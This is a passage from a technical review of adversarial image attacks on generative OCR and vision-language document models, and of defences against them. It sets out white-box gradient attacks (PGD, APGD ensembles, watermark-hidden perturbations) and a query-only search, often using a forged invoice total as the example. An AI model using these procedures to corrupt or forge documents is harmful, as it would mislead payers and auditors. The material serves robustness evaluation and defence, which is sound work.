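# Defending generative OCR against adversarial images: adversarial training, randomised preprocessing and output-consistency checks

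## How generative OCR works, how images mislead it, and how the damage is measured

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of text into text that a computer can store and search. Generative OCR does this with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in a page image and writes out the text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The output goes into databases, search systems and other software, often without a person reading it first, so a misread figure on an invoice can lead to a wrong payment.

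Pixel changes too faint for a human reader to notice can make a generative OCR model write the wrong text. There are three main candidate defences. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked images so that it learns to transcribe them correctly. Randomised preprocessing randomly changes each image, for example by adding noise or resizing it, before the model reads it. An output-consistency check transcribes the same page in several ways and treats disagreement between the transcripts as a warning.

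In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a generative OCR model using only the text it returned. They left open how well these three defences would work and how much more damage an attacker could do with access to the model's weights. No published study appears to have run that comparison in full, so the evidence comes mostly from related systems: document models, vision-language models that answer questions about text in images, and older OCR software.

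### From page image to returned text

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) includes a fictitious invoice from a supplier to a retailer for sensor modules and freight. The subtotal is 60,750.00 rupees, the tax is 10,772.50, and the last line is "TOTAL DUE (INR) 71,522.50". Suppose a clerk sends a scan of this invoice to a service that runs DeepSeek-OCR, the open-weight model that Sun and colleagues chose as their target (described in *DeepSeek-OCR*; Wei, Sun and Li, 2025).

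1. The scan arrives as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The service may compress it as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. Sun and colleagues put every image through JPEG compression at quality 95 before the model read it.
2. The software resizes the page and cuts it up. In the mode meant for large pages it makes two to nine tiles of 640×640 pixels, plus one view of the whole page at 1024×1024.
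3. The vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the image into numerical features, splits the whole-page view into 4,096 patches of 16×16 pixels. A network of 80 million parameters compares patches within small windows. A compressor then merges them sixteen to one, which leaves 256 "vision tokens", and a network of 300 million parameters relates all of these to one another. Each tile goes through the same stages and yields 100 vision tokens. An invoice cut into six tiles becomes 6 × 100 + 256 = 856 vision tokens.
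4. The decoder, a language model with 3 billion parameters, takes in the vision tokens and a short instruction. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the transcript, and repeats the step with the longer transcript as part of its input.
5. The service removes the layout coordinates and returns the rest as Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and tables.

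The third step compresses the image heavily. Each vision token stands for about 64×64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values, and an attacker can slightly change every one of them. Compression reduces accuracy even without an attack. Wei and colleagues measured about 97% precision when a page held fewer than ten text tokens per vision token, and about 60% at twenty.

Errors can carry forward during the fourth step. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), which describes a later model built on the same encoder, points out that the vision tokens stay fixed throughout decoding. If an attack has distorted them, the decoder uses the distorted version at every step, along with any wrong text it has already produced. When the visual evidence is weak, the decoder tends to rely on what text usually looks like. The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists invented text and phantom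 table rows among the results. It also reports that a software bug had kept blank pages out of the training data for a model called olmOCR 2, which then invented text when given a blank page. The model's benchmark scores were the same before and after the bug was fixed.

Older OCR systems work in separate stages. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes Tesseract, a widely used open-source program. It first analyses the layout to find blocks of text, then cuts the blocks into single lines and scales each line to a standard size. A recognition network moves along the line and gives a probability for each of 111 characters at each position. A search procedure then picks the most probable sequence. Tesseract reads each line image separately, so misreading one line, such as an address, cannot affect how it reads another, such as a total. But if the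 layout stage misses a line, the later stages cannot recover it. Many current systems are hybrids, in which a layout stage finds the regions of a page and a generative model transcribes them one at a time.

OCR products also differ in what they return. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell document services that return text with bounding boxes, the coordinates of the rectangles it occupied on the page, and that auditors in finance rely on those boxes. Plain Markdown from a generative model generally doesn't record where the text was in the image. Sun and colleagues assume a string-only interface, which takes an image and returns only the decoded text, without scores, probabilities or gradients. This assumption fits some commercial products better than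 others.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, small or inconspicuous to a person, that an attacker chooses in order to make the model misread it. If x is the clean image and δ the change, the attacker submits x′ = x + δ. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Sun and colleagues use budgets (ε) of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, with 8/255 as the main setting. At 8/255, a grey value of 200 can become anything from 192 to 208, and white paper can darken from 255 to 247. The limit applies to the image before compression. JPEG encoding can push some pixels further than ε from the original, so careful researchers state whether they measured the change before or after compression.

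Other studies limit the change differently. Song and Shmatikov don't cap the change to each pixel but penalise the total squared difference between the original and altered images, which allows a few large changes as long as most pixels change little. Converting one kind of limit into the other requires the images themselves, so results under the two are hard to compare.

A budget is also a poor guide to how much harm a change does, because so much depends on where the change falls. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, placed visible marks on 1,000 pages and ran two layout-based parsers, MinerU and PP-StructureV3, on the results. The share of the page that a mark covered explained 38% of the variation in character errors for MinerU and only 11% for PP-StructureV3. Erasing about 0.1% of a page's pixels only reduced exact answers from 63.5% to 63.1% in a question-answering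 system that used MinerU's output. Marks of nearly the same area, placed where they disturbed the page's structure, reduced them to 56.2%. A thin mark can cause a parser to skip a whole line and join the text on either side of it. The marks in this study were visible, their pixels were not optimised against the parser, and the pipelines were not generative, but the same caution applies to any budget that counts pixels.

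Adversarial damage also differs from ordinary distortion. Li and colleagues report a benchmark that re-captures the same 1,355 pages by scanning, warping, photographing a screen, changing the light and skewing. Every generative system they list stays above 85 points out of 100 in all five conditions, while PP-StructureV3 drops from about 85 on scans to 38 under skew. Generative OCR therefore copes well with ordinary distortion, but this is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare change that does harm.

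An untargeted attack corrupts the transcript in any way, while a targeted attack produces text the attacker chose, such as a smaller total on an invoice. Song and Shmatikov made Tesseract transcribe "Tuesday, May 19" in an email as "Thursday, May 21", and "5 minutes" as "50 minutes". They explain that targeting text is harder than targeting a photograph's label because the attacker must get the output's length and every character right. A pixel pattern that turns "in" into "ex" inside one word may also fail inside another, because the network uses neighbouring letters to recognise each one. Targeted attacks are more dangerous for invoices, because somebody will probably notice gibberish, but a plausible wrong total may go straight to payment.

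### What the attacker can see

Sun and colleagues order attackers by how much the model gives away:

- With the **weights**, an attacker can run the model privately and compute its gradients, which show for every pixel at once which way to push it. This is a white-box attack.
- With **scores**, such as the probability the model gives to its answer, an attacker can make a small change, see whether the score rises or falls, and estimate the gradient from many such trials.
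- With only a **label**, such as "cat" or "dog" from an image classifier, the attacker can still look for the boundary where the answer flips and then move along it towards the original image.
- With only a **string**, the attacker sees the finished transcript and nothing else.

An attacker targeting a classifier can aim for any change of label, which is easy to recognise because labels come from a known, finite list. A transcript can have any length and draws on a large vocabulary, so there is no boundary to find and no obvious point at which the attack has succeeded, and the attacker has to define a score instead. Sun and colleagues use the similarity between the returned text and the clean text, and search for pixel changes that lower it. Often the score does not change, because rounding to whole pixel values and JPEG compression can erase a small trial change, and even a change that survives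 may leave the most probable token the same at every step. The model then returns the same string, and the attacker learns almost nothing.

The ranking is somewhat debatable. A page of text holds far more information than one label, and it shows an attacker partial progress, such as one misread word on a page that is otherwise read correctly. But the text lacks structure that existing attacks can use. A better way of scoring the text could narrow the difference.

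A second reason not to rely on the string-only assumption is that DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public. An attacker who learns that a service runs an unmodified copy can prepare the image on their own computer with full gradients and upload only the finished file. An attack prepared on a different but similar model can also work, though less reliably.

### Measuring the damage

The standard measure of OCR error is the character error rate (CER). It counts the single-character substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the output into the true text, taking the shortest such list, and divides by the length of the true text:

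CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / length of true text

Sun and colleagues drive their search with a different measure, the similarity ratio ρ between two strings a and b:

ρ = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings and M is the number of characters in matching blocks. To find M, a program looks for the longest run of characters the two strings share, then repeats the search on the text to the left and right of that run until no matches remain. Identical strings score 1 and strings with no characters in common score 0.

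Now let an attack change one digit on the invoice:

- True text: TOTAL DUE (INR) 71,522.50
- Output: TOTAL DUE (INR) 11,522.50

The line has 25 characters, counting spaces, and one substitution corrects it, so CER = 1/25 = 0.04. For ρ, the first 16 characters match, up to and including the space before the amount, and so do the last 8, "1,522.50", so M = 24 and ρ = 48/50 = 0.96. Both scores are nearly perfect, but the wrong digit leaves the supplier 60,000 rupees short.

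The error in the total barely changes a score calculated over the whole page. If the invoice held 500 characters and the model got only one wrong, CER would be 0.002 and ρ would be 0.998. The leading systems in Li and colleagues' October 2026 comparison scored between 95.6 and 97.4 out of 100 for text on clean pages, which corresponds to ordinary errors of roughly 3 to 4%. Those errors would hide the altered total in a page-level score.

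Many benchmarks normalise text before they count errors, which can hide more of the damage. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) describes a common filter that keeps letters and digits but drops spaces, punctuation and symbols. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of false financial facts that this filter would hide: "16,950" read as "16.950", and "(1,200)", where the brackets mean a negative number, read as "1,200". The filter makes the two versions of each number identical, so the CER is zero.

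CER is still a fair summary of a whole page. Nguyen and Zang asked people to rate transcriptions, and normalised CER matched the ratings at least as closely as a new measure that weights each error by its severity. The weighted measure was better for identifying which errors mattered. But the errors in their data were ordinary OCR mistakes, which fall on important and unimportant characters alike. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which characters are misread, so CER should track harm less closely than it did in their data.

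He and colleagues had experts mark 9,481 facts on 859 financial pages, then ran 13 systems on the pages with no attack and counted how many facts were preserved. Two systems could differ by only 0.12 points on ROUGE-1, a score for shared words, but by 7.22 points on the share of facts they got right. DeepSeek-OCR preserved 93.5% of the numbers and 83.5% of the currency symbols and units. Lonkar concludes that amounts, signs and identifiers need their own pass marks, so that a good average elsewhere on the page cannot make up for errors in them. For an invoice, the natural test is whether the total is exactly right.

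The choice of reference text can change a published character error rate (CER). Sun and colleagues compute CER against the true text, so their figure includes both the model's ordinary mistakes and those the attack caused. Chen and colleagues compute it against the parser's own output on the clean page, which isolates the change caused by the attack but treats any mistake in that output as correct.

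The second is the software that computes ρ. Python's standard *difflib* module can give a different ratio when the two strings are swapped. For example, "tide" against "diet" gives 0.25, but "diet" against "tide" gives 0.5. By default, it also treats as "junk" any item whose repeats make up more than 1% of a sequence of 200 items or more. On a page of English, this includes the space and most common letters, so two laboratories could report different values of ρ for the same pair of transcripts unless they state this setting.

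Studies of questions about documents ("What is the total due?") mostly use a score called average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, introduced. Let NL be the edit distance between the model's answer and a correct answer, divided by the length of the longer of the two. For each question:

s = 1 − NL if NL < τ, and s = 0 otherwise

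ANLS is the average of s over all questions, using the best match where a question has several accepted answers. The threshold τ is usually 0.5 because, according to *InfographicVQA* (2021), an answer that differs by more than half is probably wrong for some reason other than misread characters and should score zero. *DocIntent* (2026) still uses 0.5, although *Where is this coming from?* (2025) points out that no validation study supported that figure. In its own test, three people judged 100 pairs of answers and passages, and a more lenient similarity cut-off of 0.3 best separated matches from mismatches.

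With either threshold, the answer "11,522.50" in place of "71,522.50" has one wrong character in nine and scores 0.89. ANLS is designed to penalise small reading errors only lightly, so an attack that causes such an error barely lowers the score.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that meet a stated definition of failure:

ASR = inputs that meet the definition / inputs attacked

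The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how success is defined. Song and Shmatikov's attacks on single words succeed only if Tesseract outputs exactly the word they chose. Sun and colleagues count an untargeted attack as a success if the output is not empty and its ρ against the clean transcript is 0.05 or less. For an output of unchanged length, that means at most 5% of the characters still match. None of the nine pages in their pilot met this rule, but an ASR of zero does not rule out a great deal of damage. On a demonstration page outside the pilot, the model fell into a loop and the output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. The transcript was unusable, but its ρ was 0.0571, so the attack would have counted as a failure. The invoice with the wrong total, with a ρ of 0.998, would also have counted as a failure.

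Other studies report no ASR. Nguyen Tien and Le instead report the drop in a task score, for attacks that move bounding boxes and alter text as well as pixels. On a set of forms, an attack prepared on the document model LayoutLMv3 lowered that model's score by 29 points and LayoutLMv2's by 55.5 points. A score drop and an ASR measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

### Restored share and the interface gap

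Comparing defences across such varied studies takes a common scale. The restored share is the part of the lost accuracy that a defence wins back:

restored share = (defended accuracy under attack − undefended accuracy under attack) / (undefended clean accuracy − undefended accuracy under attack)

Zero means the defence recovered none of the accuracy lost to the attack, and 1 means it recovered all of it. A negative value means the defence reduced accuracy further. "Accuracy" can be any score where higher is better, such as the share of invoices with exactly the right total, as long as all three terms use the same score. If that score is 1 − CER, it can be negative, because CER can exceed 1. The runaway transcript above, for example, contains so much extra text that its CER against the clean output is at least 2.5. Setting negative accuracies to zero avoids nonsensical results.

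The interface gap is the difference in damage between the best white-box attack and the best string-only attack on the same model at the same budget, where damage means clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack:

interface gap = white-box damage − string-only damage

The figures in this table are invented. They show the share of invoices whose total a model reads exactly right.

| Invented example | No attack | String-only attack | White-box attack |
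|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Defended model | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The restored share is (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.75 against the string-only attacker and (0.25 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.125 against the attacker with the weights. A laboratory that tested only through the public interface would report that the defence recovers three quarters of the loss. The interface gap of the undefended model is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so in this example most of the model's apparent safety comes from the attacker not having the weights. The defence widens the gap slightly, to 0.68 − 0.03 = 0.65.

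The restored share leaves out the accuracy that the defence loses on clean pages, here two points, which should be reported beside it. It is also unstable when the attack is weak. If a string-only attack lowers accuracy only from 0.95 to 0.93, a defence that brings it back to 0.94 has a restored share of one half, based on a single point that could easily be noise. Sun and colleagues' pilot suggests that string-only attacks may well be weak. An output-consistency check flags a page without correcting it, so a study has to specify whether a flagged page counts as right, wrong or unread for the formula to be meaningful.

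Both quantities also depend on the attacks known so far. The white-box upper bound is the damage done by the strongest known white-box attack at a given budget, so it is an estimate of the worst case. A stronger white-box attack would raise it and widen the interface gap, while a more effective string-only search would narrow the gap without any change to the model.

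## Estimating the worst case with access to the model's weights

A company whose customers see only transcripts still has good reason to test its defences with white-box attacks. Some attackers will have the weights. A test that uses only transcripts also measures how good the attacker's search is, not just how good the defence is. For a given limit on how much an image can be altered, attackers with and without the weights choose from the same set of images and differ only in how easily they can find a harmful one. If harmful images remain in that set after the company adds a defence, a better search method may later find them. Gradients are the most efficient known way to check whether such images exist.

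In symbols, the worst case for a page x is the largest damage that any permitted change can do:

worst case(x) = max damage(x + δ), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Nobody can try every δ, and the one an attack finds may do much less damage than the worst one. A successful attack therefore proves that a model is fragile, but a failed attack may just have missed a δ that works. The white-box result is an upper bound only in the sense that weaker attackers should not exceed it. If a string-only attack does more damage at the same budget, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

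Defences that use rounding or random changes to the image make this kind of failure likely, because they can make the gradient useless without removing the harmful images. *TopoReformer* (2025), a paper on an OCR defence, reports that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that several earlier defences gave a false sense of security for this reason. Researchers therefore also run gradient-free attacks, which Sun and colleagues describe as a standard way to expose such defences.

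A weak attack can overestimate a model's worst-case accuracy, even when the model has no defence. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, while it answered questions about text in photographs. A single gradient attack cut its accuracy from 42.9% to 6.2% at a budget of 4/255, and to 6.5% at 8/255. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so worst-case accuracy can't be higher at 8/255. The attack must have missed harmful images at that budget, where a stronger procedure reduced accuracy to zero. On general questions about photographs, the same two attacks reduced accuracy to 26.3% and 0%.

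### Projected gradient descent on a model that writes text

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up a perturbation in many small steps. Suppose an attacker wants the invoice total to come out as 11,522.50 instead of 71,522.50, with a budget ε of 8/255 and a step size α of 2/255. The attacker starts from the clean scan and repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on the current image and compute a loss, a number that shows how far the model is from writing the desired text y. The usual choice is the token-level loss that developers also use in training:

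   L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x + δ)

P is the probability that the model gives to each token of y, given the tokens before it.
2. Backpropagate through the model to get the gradient of L with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that lowers L: δ ← δ − α · sign(∇L). In an untargeted attack, y is the correct transcript and the minus sign becomes a plus, so that L rises.
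4. Clip every δᵢ to the range −ε to ε, and every pixel value to the range 0 to 255. A grey value of 200 that moves down at every step reaches 192 after four steps and stays there.
5. Round every pixel value to a whole number, because ordinary image files store only whole numbers.

Access to the weights helps an attacker so much because the token-level loss can reveal progress before the output changes. Suppose one step of the attack doubles the probability of "1" at the start of the total, from 0.001 to 0.002. The model still writes "7", so an attacker who sees only the output string sees no change, while one with the weights sees the loss fall by log 2, about 0.69, and also learns in which direction to change each pixel next.

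With steps of exactly 2/255, the pixel values stay whole without rounding. Smaller or adaptive steps produce fractions, and an attacker who rounds only at the end may lose part of the attack's effect. Rounding at every step avoids this.

The loss is computed as if the model had written the desired text so far, but in actual use the model continues from its own output. One early mistake can make the rest of the transcript diverge from the desired text, even when the average loss is low. An attacker therefore has to have the model generate the full transcript to check whether the attack worked.

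Another difficulty is that the loss keeps rewarding higher probabilities for tokens that are already right. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, found in early experiments that it stopped improving before the model gave the answer they wanted. They designed an alternative based on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

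Lₜ = (highest logit at position t) − (logit of yₜ)

The loss for the whole answer is the average of Lₜ over all positions. If "7" has a logit of 12.0 and the attacker's "1" has 9.5, Lₜ at that position is 2.5. Lₜ is zero where the attacker's token already has the highest logit, so the gradient acts only on the tokens that still have to change.

Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, had already used almost the same loss, with a sum in place of the average. They adapted it from Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack on image classifiers. They attacked the smallest version of TrOCR, a generative model with 62 million parameters that reads one line of text at a time. In one example, an invisible change to a handwritten line made the model read "may not injure" as "may now injure".

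On a standard handwriting dataset, Beerens and Higham's untargeted attacks raised the character error rate (CER) above 1 without visibly changing the images. Their targeted attacks on a single token succeeded about 25% of the time, in a demanding test where the target was the token that the model ranked tenth. They measured the total size of the change to each image, as Song and Shmatikov did, so their results don't correspond to any particular ε.

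### Getting a gradient through the preprocessing

PGD needs an unbroken calculation from the pixels of the submitted file to the loss. Sun and colleagues point out that JPEG encoding, tiling, file handling and decoding all break it in a deployed OCR service. They break it in different ways, and some are easier to repair than others:

- JPEG compression rounds the numbers that describe each small block of the image. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction.
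- Tiling involves a choice of how many tiles to cut, and a choice has no gradient. But where the software bases this choice on the page's dimensions, changing pixel values doesn't affect it. The attacker can fix the tiles once, and cutting out a fixed tile does no harm to the gradient.
- Resizing replaces pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours, which does have a gradient. Ordinary image software simply doesn't keep track of it.
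- Decoding picks the most probable token, which is another choice. The token-level loss avoids this problem because it scores a text that the attacker supplies.

One remedy is a differentiable copy of the pipeline. Pintore and colleagues rewrote the resizing and normalisation steps of two document models so that gradients could pass through them. One of the models, Pix2Struct, prints the user's question as a header above the page before reading it. Because an attacker can't alter that header, Pintore and colleagues excluded it from the updates. They used the copies only to craft the attacks, then saved the images and tested them on unmodified versions of the models. This test matters because a copy is never quite exact, and an attack can exploit the differences.

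The other remedy is an approximate gradient, known as a straight-through gradient. The attacker runs the real preprocessing, including the rounding, in the forward pass, then uses the gradient of a smooth substitute that ignores the rounding in the backward pass. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* to attack three document systems. The approximation should work well when rounding changes values only a little, as in mild JPEG compression, and less well when compression is heavy.

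### The APGD-Ensemble procedure

Plain PGD depends on its step size, because it overshoots when steps are too large and stalls when they are too small. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size during the attack. In the experiments in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), fixed-step versions soon levelled off while APGD kept finding stronger perturbations. Numerical precision also matters, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports significantly stronger attacks with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, which take less compute.

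Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, combined several APGD attacks into a procedure that Malik and colleagues call APGD-Ensemble. For questions about images, it runs as follows:

1. Run APGD for 100 iterations in 16-bit arithmetic, trying to push the model away from one correct answer. Repeat this for the five most common of the ten answers that people gave to the question.
2. After each run, set aside every image on which the model's score has already fallen to zero.
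3. Attack the remaining images in 32-bit arithmetic. Start from the perturbation that did the most damage so far, and use the same correct answer.
4. If the model still scores above zero, run targeted attacks that push it to answer "Maybe" and then "Word". For questions about text in photographs, the second target proved unnecessary.

The model fails on most images in the early rounds, which need little computation, leaving more computing time for the difficult ones. Using several correct answers helps because a perturbation that suppresses one wording may leave another intact. For image captioning, the procedure uses five human-written captions per image and sets an image aside once its score falls below about a tenth of the model's normal level.

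Schlarmann and colleagues compared the ensemble with an earlier single attack on 200 captioning images, using OpenFlamingo with an adversarially trained vision encoder and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The model's caption score was 55.6 under the earlier attack and 21.7 under the ensemble, so well over half of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the earlier attack. Averaged over all the settings they compared, the ensemble took 40 minutes and the earlier attack took more than five hours.

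The number of iterations can matter just as much. Targeted attacks on undefended LLaVA at 2/255 produced the attacker's sentence 59.3% of the time with 500 iterations and every time with 10,000. At 4/255, 500 iterations were enough to produce it every time. The ensemble also reduced LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 37.1% to 0.5% at 2/255 and to zero at 4/255. Both budgets are smaller than the main setting in Sun and colleagues' study, which is 8/255.

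The procedure needs some changes for OCR. A page normally has one correct transcript, so there are no alternative answers to attack in turn. A tester could instead vary the loss or aim for different kinds of failure, such as stopping early or repeating text endlessly. The rule for setting pages aside would also have to match the harm being tested. For invoices, the rule might depend on whether the total is still exactly right.

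### Forged answers on invoices

The study by Pintore and colleagues is the closest to the invoice example. They attacked Pix2Struct (282 million parameters) and Donut (176 million), which answer questions from a page image without a separate OCR step. Both models generate their answers token by token, but neither transcribed whole pages in this study. The test set held 1,000 invoice pages with five questions each.

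Pintore and colleagues attacked Pix2Struct with a budget of 8/255 over the whole page, 20 PGD steps and the ordinary token-level loss. For Donut, which was harder to attack, they used a budget of 32/255, 100 steps and the logit loss. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer matched the target exactly.

When the attack targeted one question per page, it succeeded close to 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% of the time on Donut. The answers to the other questions mostly did not change, so they would do little to reveal a forged total.

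Success fell as the attacker tried to control more answers at once. To target several answers, the attacker minimises the sum of their losses, and the attack succeeds only if every answer matches its target. The success rate declined gradually on Pix2Struct but was almost zero on Donut with just two answers. Changing the supplier's name, the bank account and the total on the same page is therefore much harder than changing only the total.

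Pintore and colleagues also confined the changes to a square in the bottom-right corner, where a stamp or logo might go. Its sides were 15% of the page's shorter dimension, and the budget inside it was 96/255. The attack still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct for a single answer, but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

The target answers were fixed phrases such as "No Answer" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for false amounts too, but did not test any. A short stock phrase may be easier or harder to produce than one altered digit in a long number, so the success rates can't be assumed to apply to a changed total.

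Their untargeted results need more caution because they counted any answer that differed from the correct one as a success. A single gradient step was enough to produce many wrong answers, but the two models had average similarity scores (ANLS) of only 51% and 41% on the clean invoices, so some of the "successful" attacks may have hit questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

### Attacks hidden in a watermark

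Han and colleagues tested larger and more recent models with a different kind of attack. They printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across each page in pale diagonal letters, as many companies do, and then changed only the pixels inside the letter strokes, which covered about 8% of the page.

The attack uses no questions, answers or transcripts. It compares the vision tokens for the clean page and the attacked page. For each token i, the loss is the cosine similarity between the clean features zᵢᶜ and the attacked features zᵢᵃ, with negative values set to zero:

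ℓᵢ = max(0, cos(zᵢᶜ, zᵢᵃ))

A value of 1 means the features point in the same direction as before, and 0 means they are unrelated to the originals or point the opposite way. The attacker lowers this loss over 250 updates. Because the calculation stops before the language model, the attacker doesn't have to compute gradients through a long transcript, and one altered page can spoil the answers to many questions.

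A simple average of ℓᵢ can hide areas of the page that the attack has barely touched. Han and colleagues therefore divided the tokens into groups, such as the blocks of a page layout, and gave the most weight to the groups that still resembled the clean page. They tested both versions on 1,285 document pages with 5,349 questions. The attack success rates (ASRs) below count only questions that the model answered correctly on the clean page. A language model judged whether the new answer was wrong, off-topic or missing.

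| Change to the page | ASR on Qwen2.5-VL | ASR on InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain watermark | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| Watermark with random noise in the strokes | 5.21% | 8.29% |
| Optimised watermark, simple average | 87.60% | 69.69% |
| Optimised watermark, grouped loss | 96.81% | 71.93% |

The random noise was about as strong as the optimised changes and affected the same pixels, so neither the watermark nor the size of the changes explains the damage. Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text readable in about 98% of their ratings, for both plain and optimised watermarks.

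The two versions of the loss also show that a white-box result depends on the attack. A tester who used only the simple average would have concluded that Qwen2.5-VL could still resist about one attack in eight. With the grouped loss, it resisted about one in thirty.

The watermark's position mattered for InternVL2.5 but not for Qwen2.5-VL. On a subset of 200 pages, Han and colleagues moved most of the strokes into the empty background. The attack then succeeded 22% of the time on InternVL2.5, compared with 64% when the strokes lay mostly over text, but it still succeeded 99% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL. Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen relates distant parts of the page to one another, while InternVL mainly reads separate tiles alongside a small overview. DeepSeek-OCR also combines tiles with a view of the whole page, so it might behave more like InternVL, although its overview is much larger.

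These attacks had a budget of ε = 0.5 inside the strokes, so a pixel value could change by half its full range. That is about sixteen times the 8/255 that Sun and colleagues allow, but it applies to only about a twelfth of the page. Based on figures that Han and colleagues give for a subset of pages, the root mean square of the optimised changes over the whole page is roughly 9/255 for Qwen and 15/255 for InternVL, excluding the watermark itself. The total change is therefore of a similar order to that of a full-page attack, but it is concentrated in visible marks that readers expect to see. A success rate of 97% under this budget doesn't imply the same rate at 8/255 over a whole page.

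Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, a vision-language model with 1.2 billion parameters that transcribes pages. Its layout stage also determines how each region is treated, and a separate stage reads the contents. On 1,651 pages, the text edit distance, where 0 is a perfect transcript, was 0.055 on clean pages and 0.064 with plain watermarks. It rose to 0.839 with optimised watermarks, which means that most of the text was wrong or missing.

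An experiment on 200 pages swapped the layout decisions between the clean and attacked versions to locate the fault. When the model used the attacked page for both layout and reading, the edit distance was 0.847. It fell to 0.072 when the model read the attacked pixels using regions from the clean page, but was 0.843 when it read clean pixels using regions from the attacked page. Most of the damage therefore came from the layout stage. On 37 of the 200 pages, the model found no regions at all, so it had nothing to read.

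This result doesn't show that the reading stage is robust. Han and colleagues optimised the watermark only against the features that the layout stage uses, and an attack aimed at the reading stage might also succeed. A service could use the result in practice by comparing the detected regions with the amount of ink on the page and treating a full page with no regions as suspicious.

Preparing one adversarial page took about 17 minutes for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 minutes for InternVL2.5, which is slow for a large test but quick enough for a criminal altering one valuable invoice. The attacker needs access to the vision encoder that the service uses, although some altered pages also fool closely related models. Shrinking the page before the model reads it considerably weakens the attack on Qwen2.5-VL.

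### DeepSeek-OCR and GOT-OCR

There appears to be no published white-box attack on DeepSeek-OCR or on GOT-OCR, an earlier generative model in the same line. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, attacked GOT-OCR2 to make it harder for students to copy assignments into a chatbot. They used the public version of the model, so they could have computed gradients, but all three of their adversarial methods use only the returned text.

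The missing result seems obtainable with enough effort. DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public, JPEG compression at quality 95 is mild, and both remedies for broken gradients apply to its preprocessing. Attacking only the vision tokens would also avoid backpropagating through a 3-billion-parameter decoder for a transcript of several thousand characters.

The damage from such an attack is harder to predict. DeepSeek-OCR has no separate layout stage, so it has no exact counterpart to the failure that accounts for most of MinerU2.5's errors. But each of its vision tokens represents a large area of the page, so distorting a few of them could affect a lot of text. Severe damage at 8/255 seems likely, given how every undefended model in these studies fared. Nobody can calculate the interface gap for DeepSeek-OCR until somebody runs the attack.

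## Attacking with nothing but the returned text

An attacker without the weights has two main options. They can submit many slightly altered versions of a page and learn from the returned transcripts which changes cause errors, or they can prepare the image on a model whose weights are public and hope it also works against the service. The string-only side of the interface gap is the damage done by the stronger of these two attacks.

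### A search guided by pairs of transcripts

Sun and colleagues tested their search on DeepSeek-OCR, but it would run against any service that accepts an image and returns text. The attacker needs a loss to lower, and has to compute it from two strings. In an untargeted attack, the loss is the similarity ratio ρ between the new transcript and the clean one:

L(x′) = ρ(f(x′), y₀)

Here f(x′) is the text that the service returns for the altered image x′, and y₀ is the text it returned for the clean page. In a targeted attack, the attacker writes out the whole desired transcript yₜ and lowers a different loss:

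L(x′) = 1 − ρ(f(x′), yₜ)

After one call to get the clean transcript, the search repeats these steps:

1. Draw four random patterns, u₁ to u₄, each the size of the page. Every value in a pattern comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Submit two probes for each pattern. One is the current image plus h times the pattern, and the other is the current image minus h times the pattern. The number h sets the size of the probe. Clip both probes to the budget before submitting them.
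3. Compute the loss for each of the eight transcripts and combine them into an estimate of the gradient:

   ĝ = ¼ Σᵢ [L(x′ + h·uᵢ) − L(x′ − h·uᵢ)] / (2h) · uᵢ

4. Move the image against ĝ with Adam, a standard optimiser. Adam scales each pixel's step by the recent size of that pixel's estimates, so the length of the step hardly depends on how large the differences in loss are.
5. Clip every pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range.
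6. Submit the updated image and keep it if its loss is the lowest so far. Stop early if the loss has fallen to 5% of its starting value.

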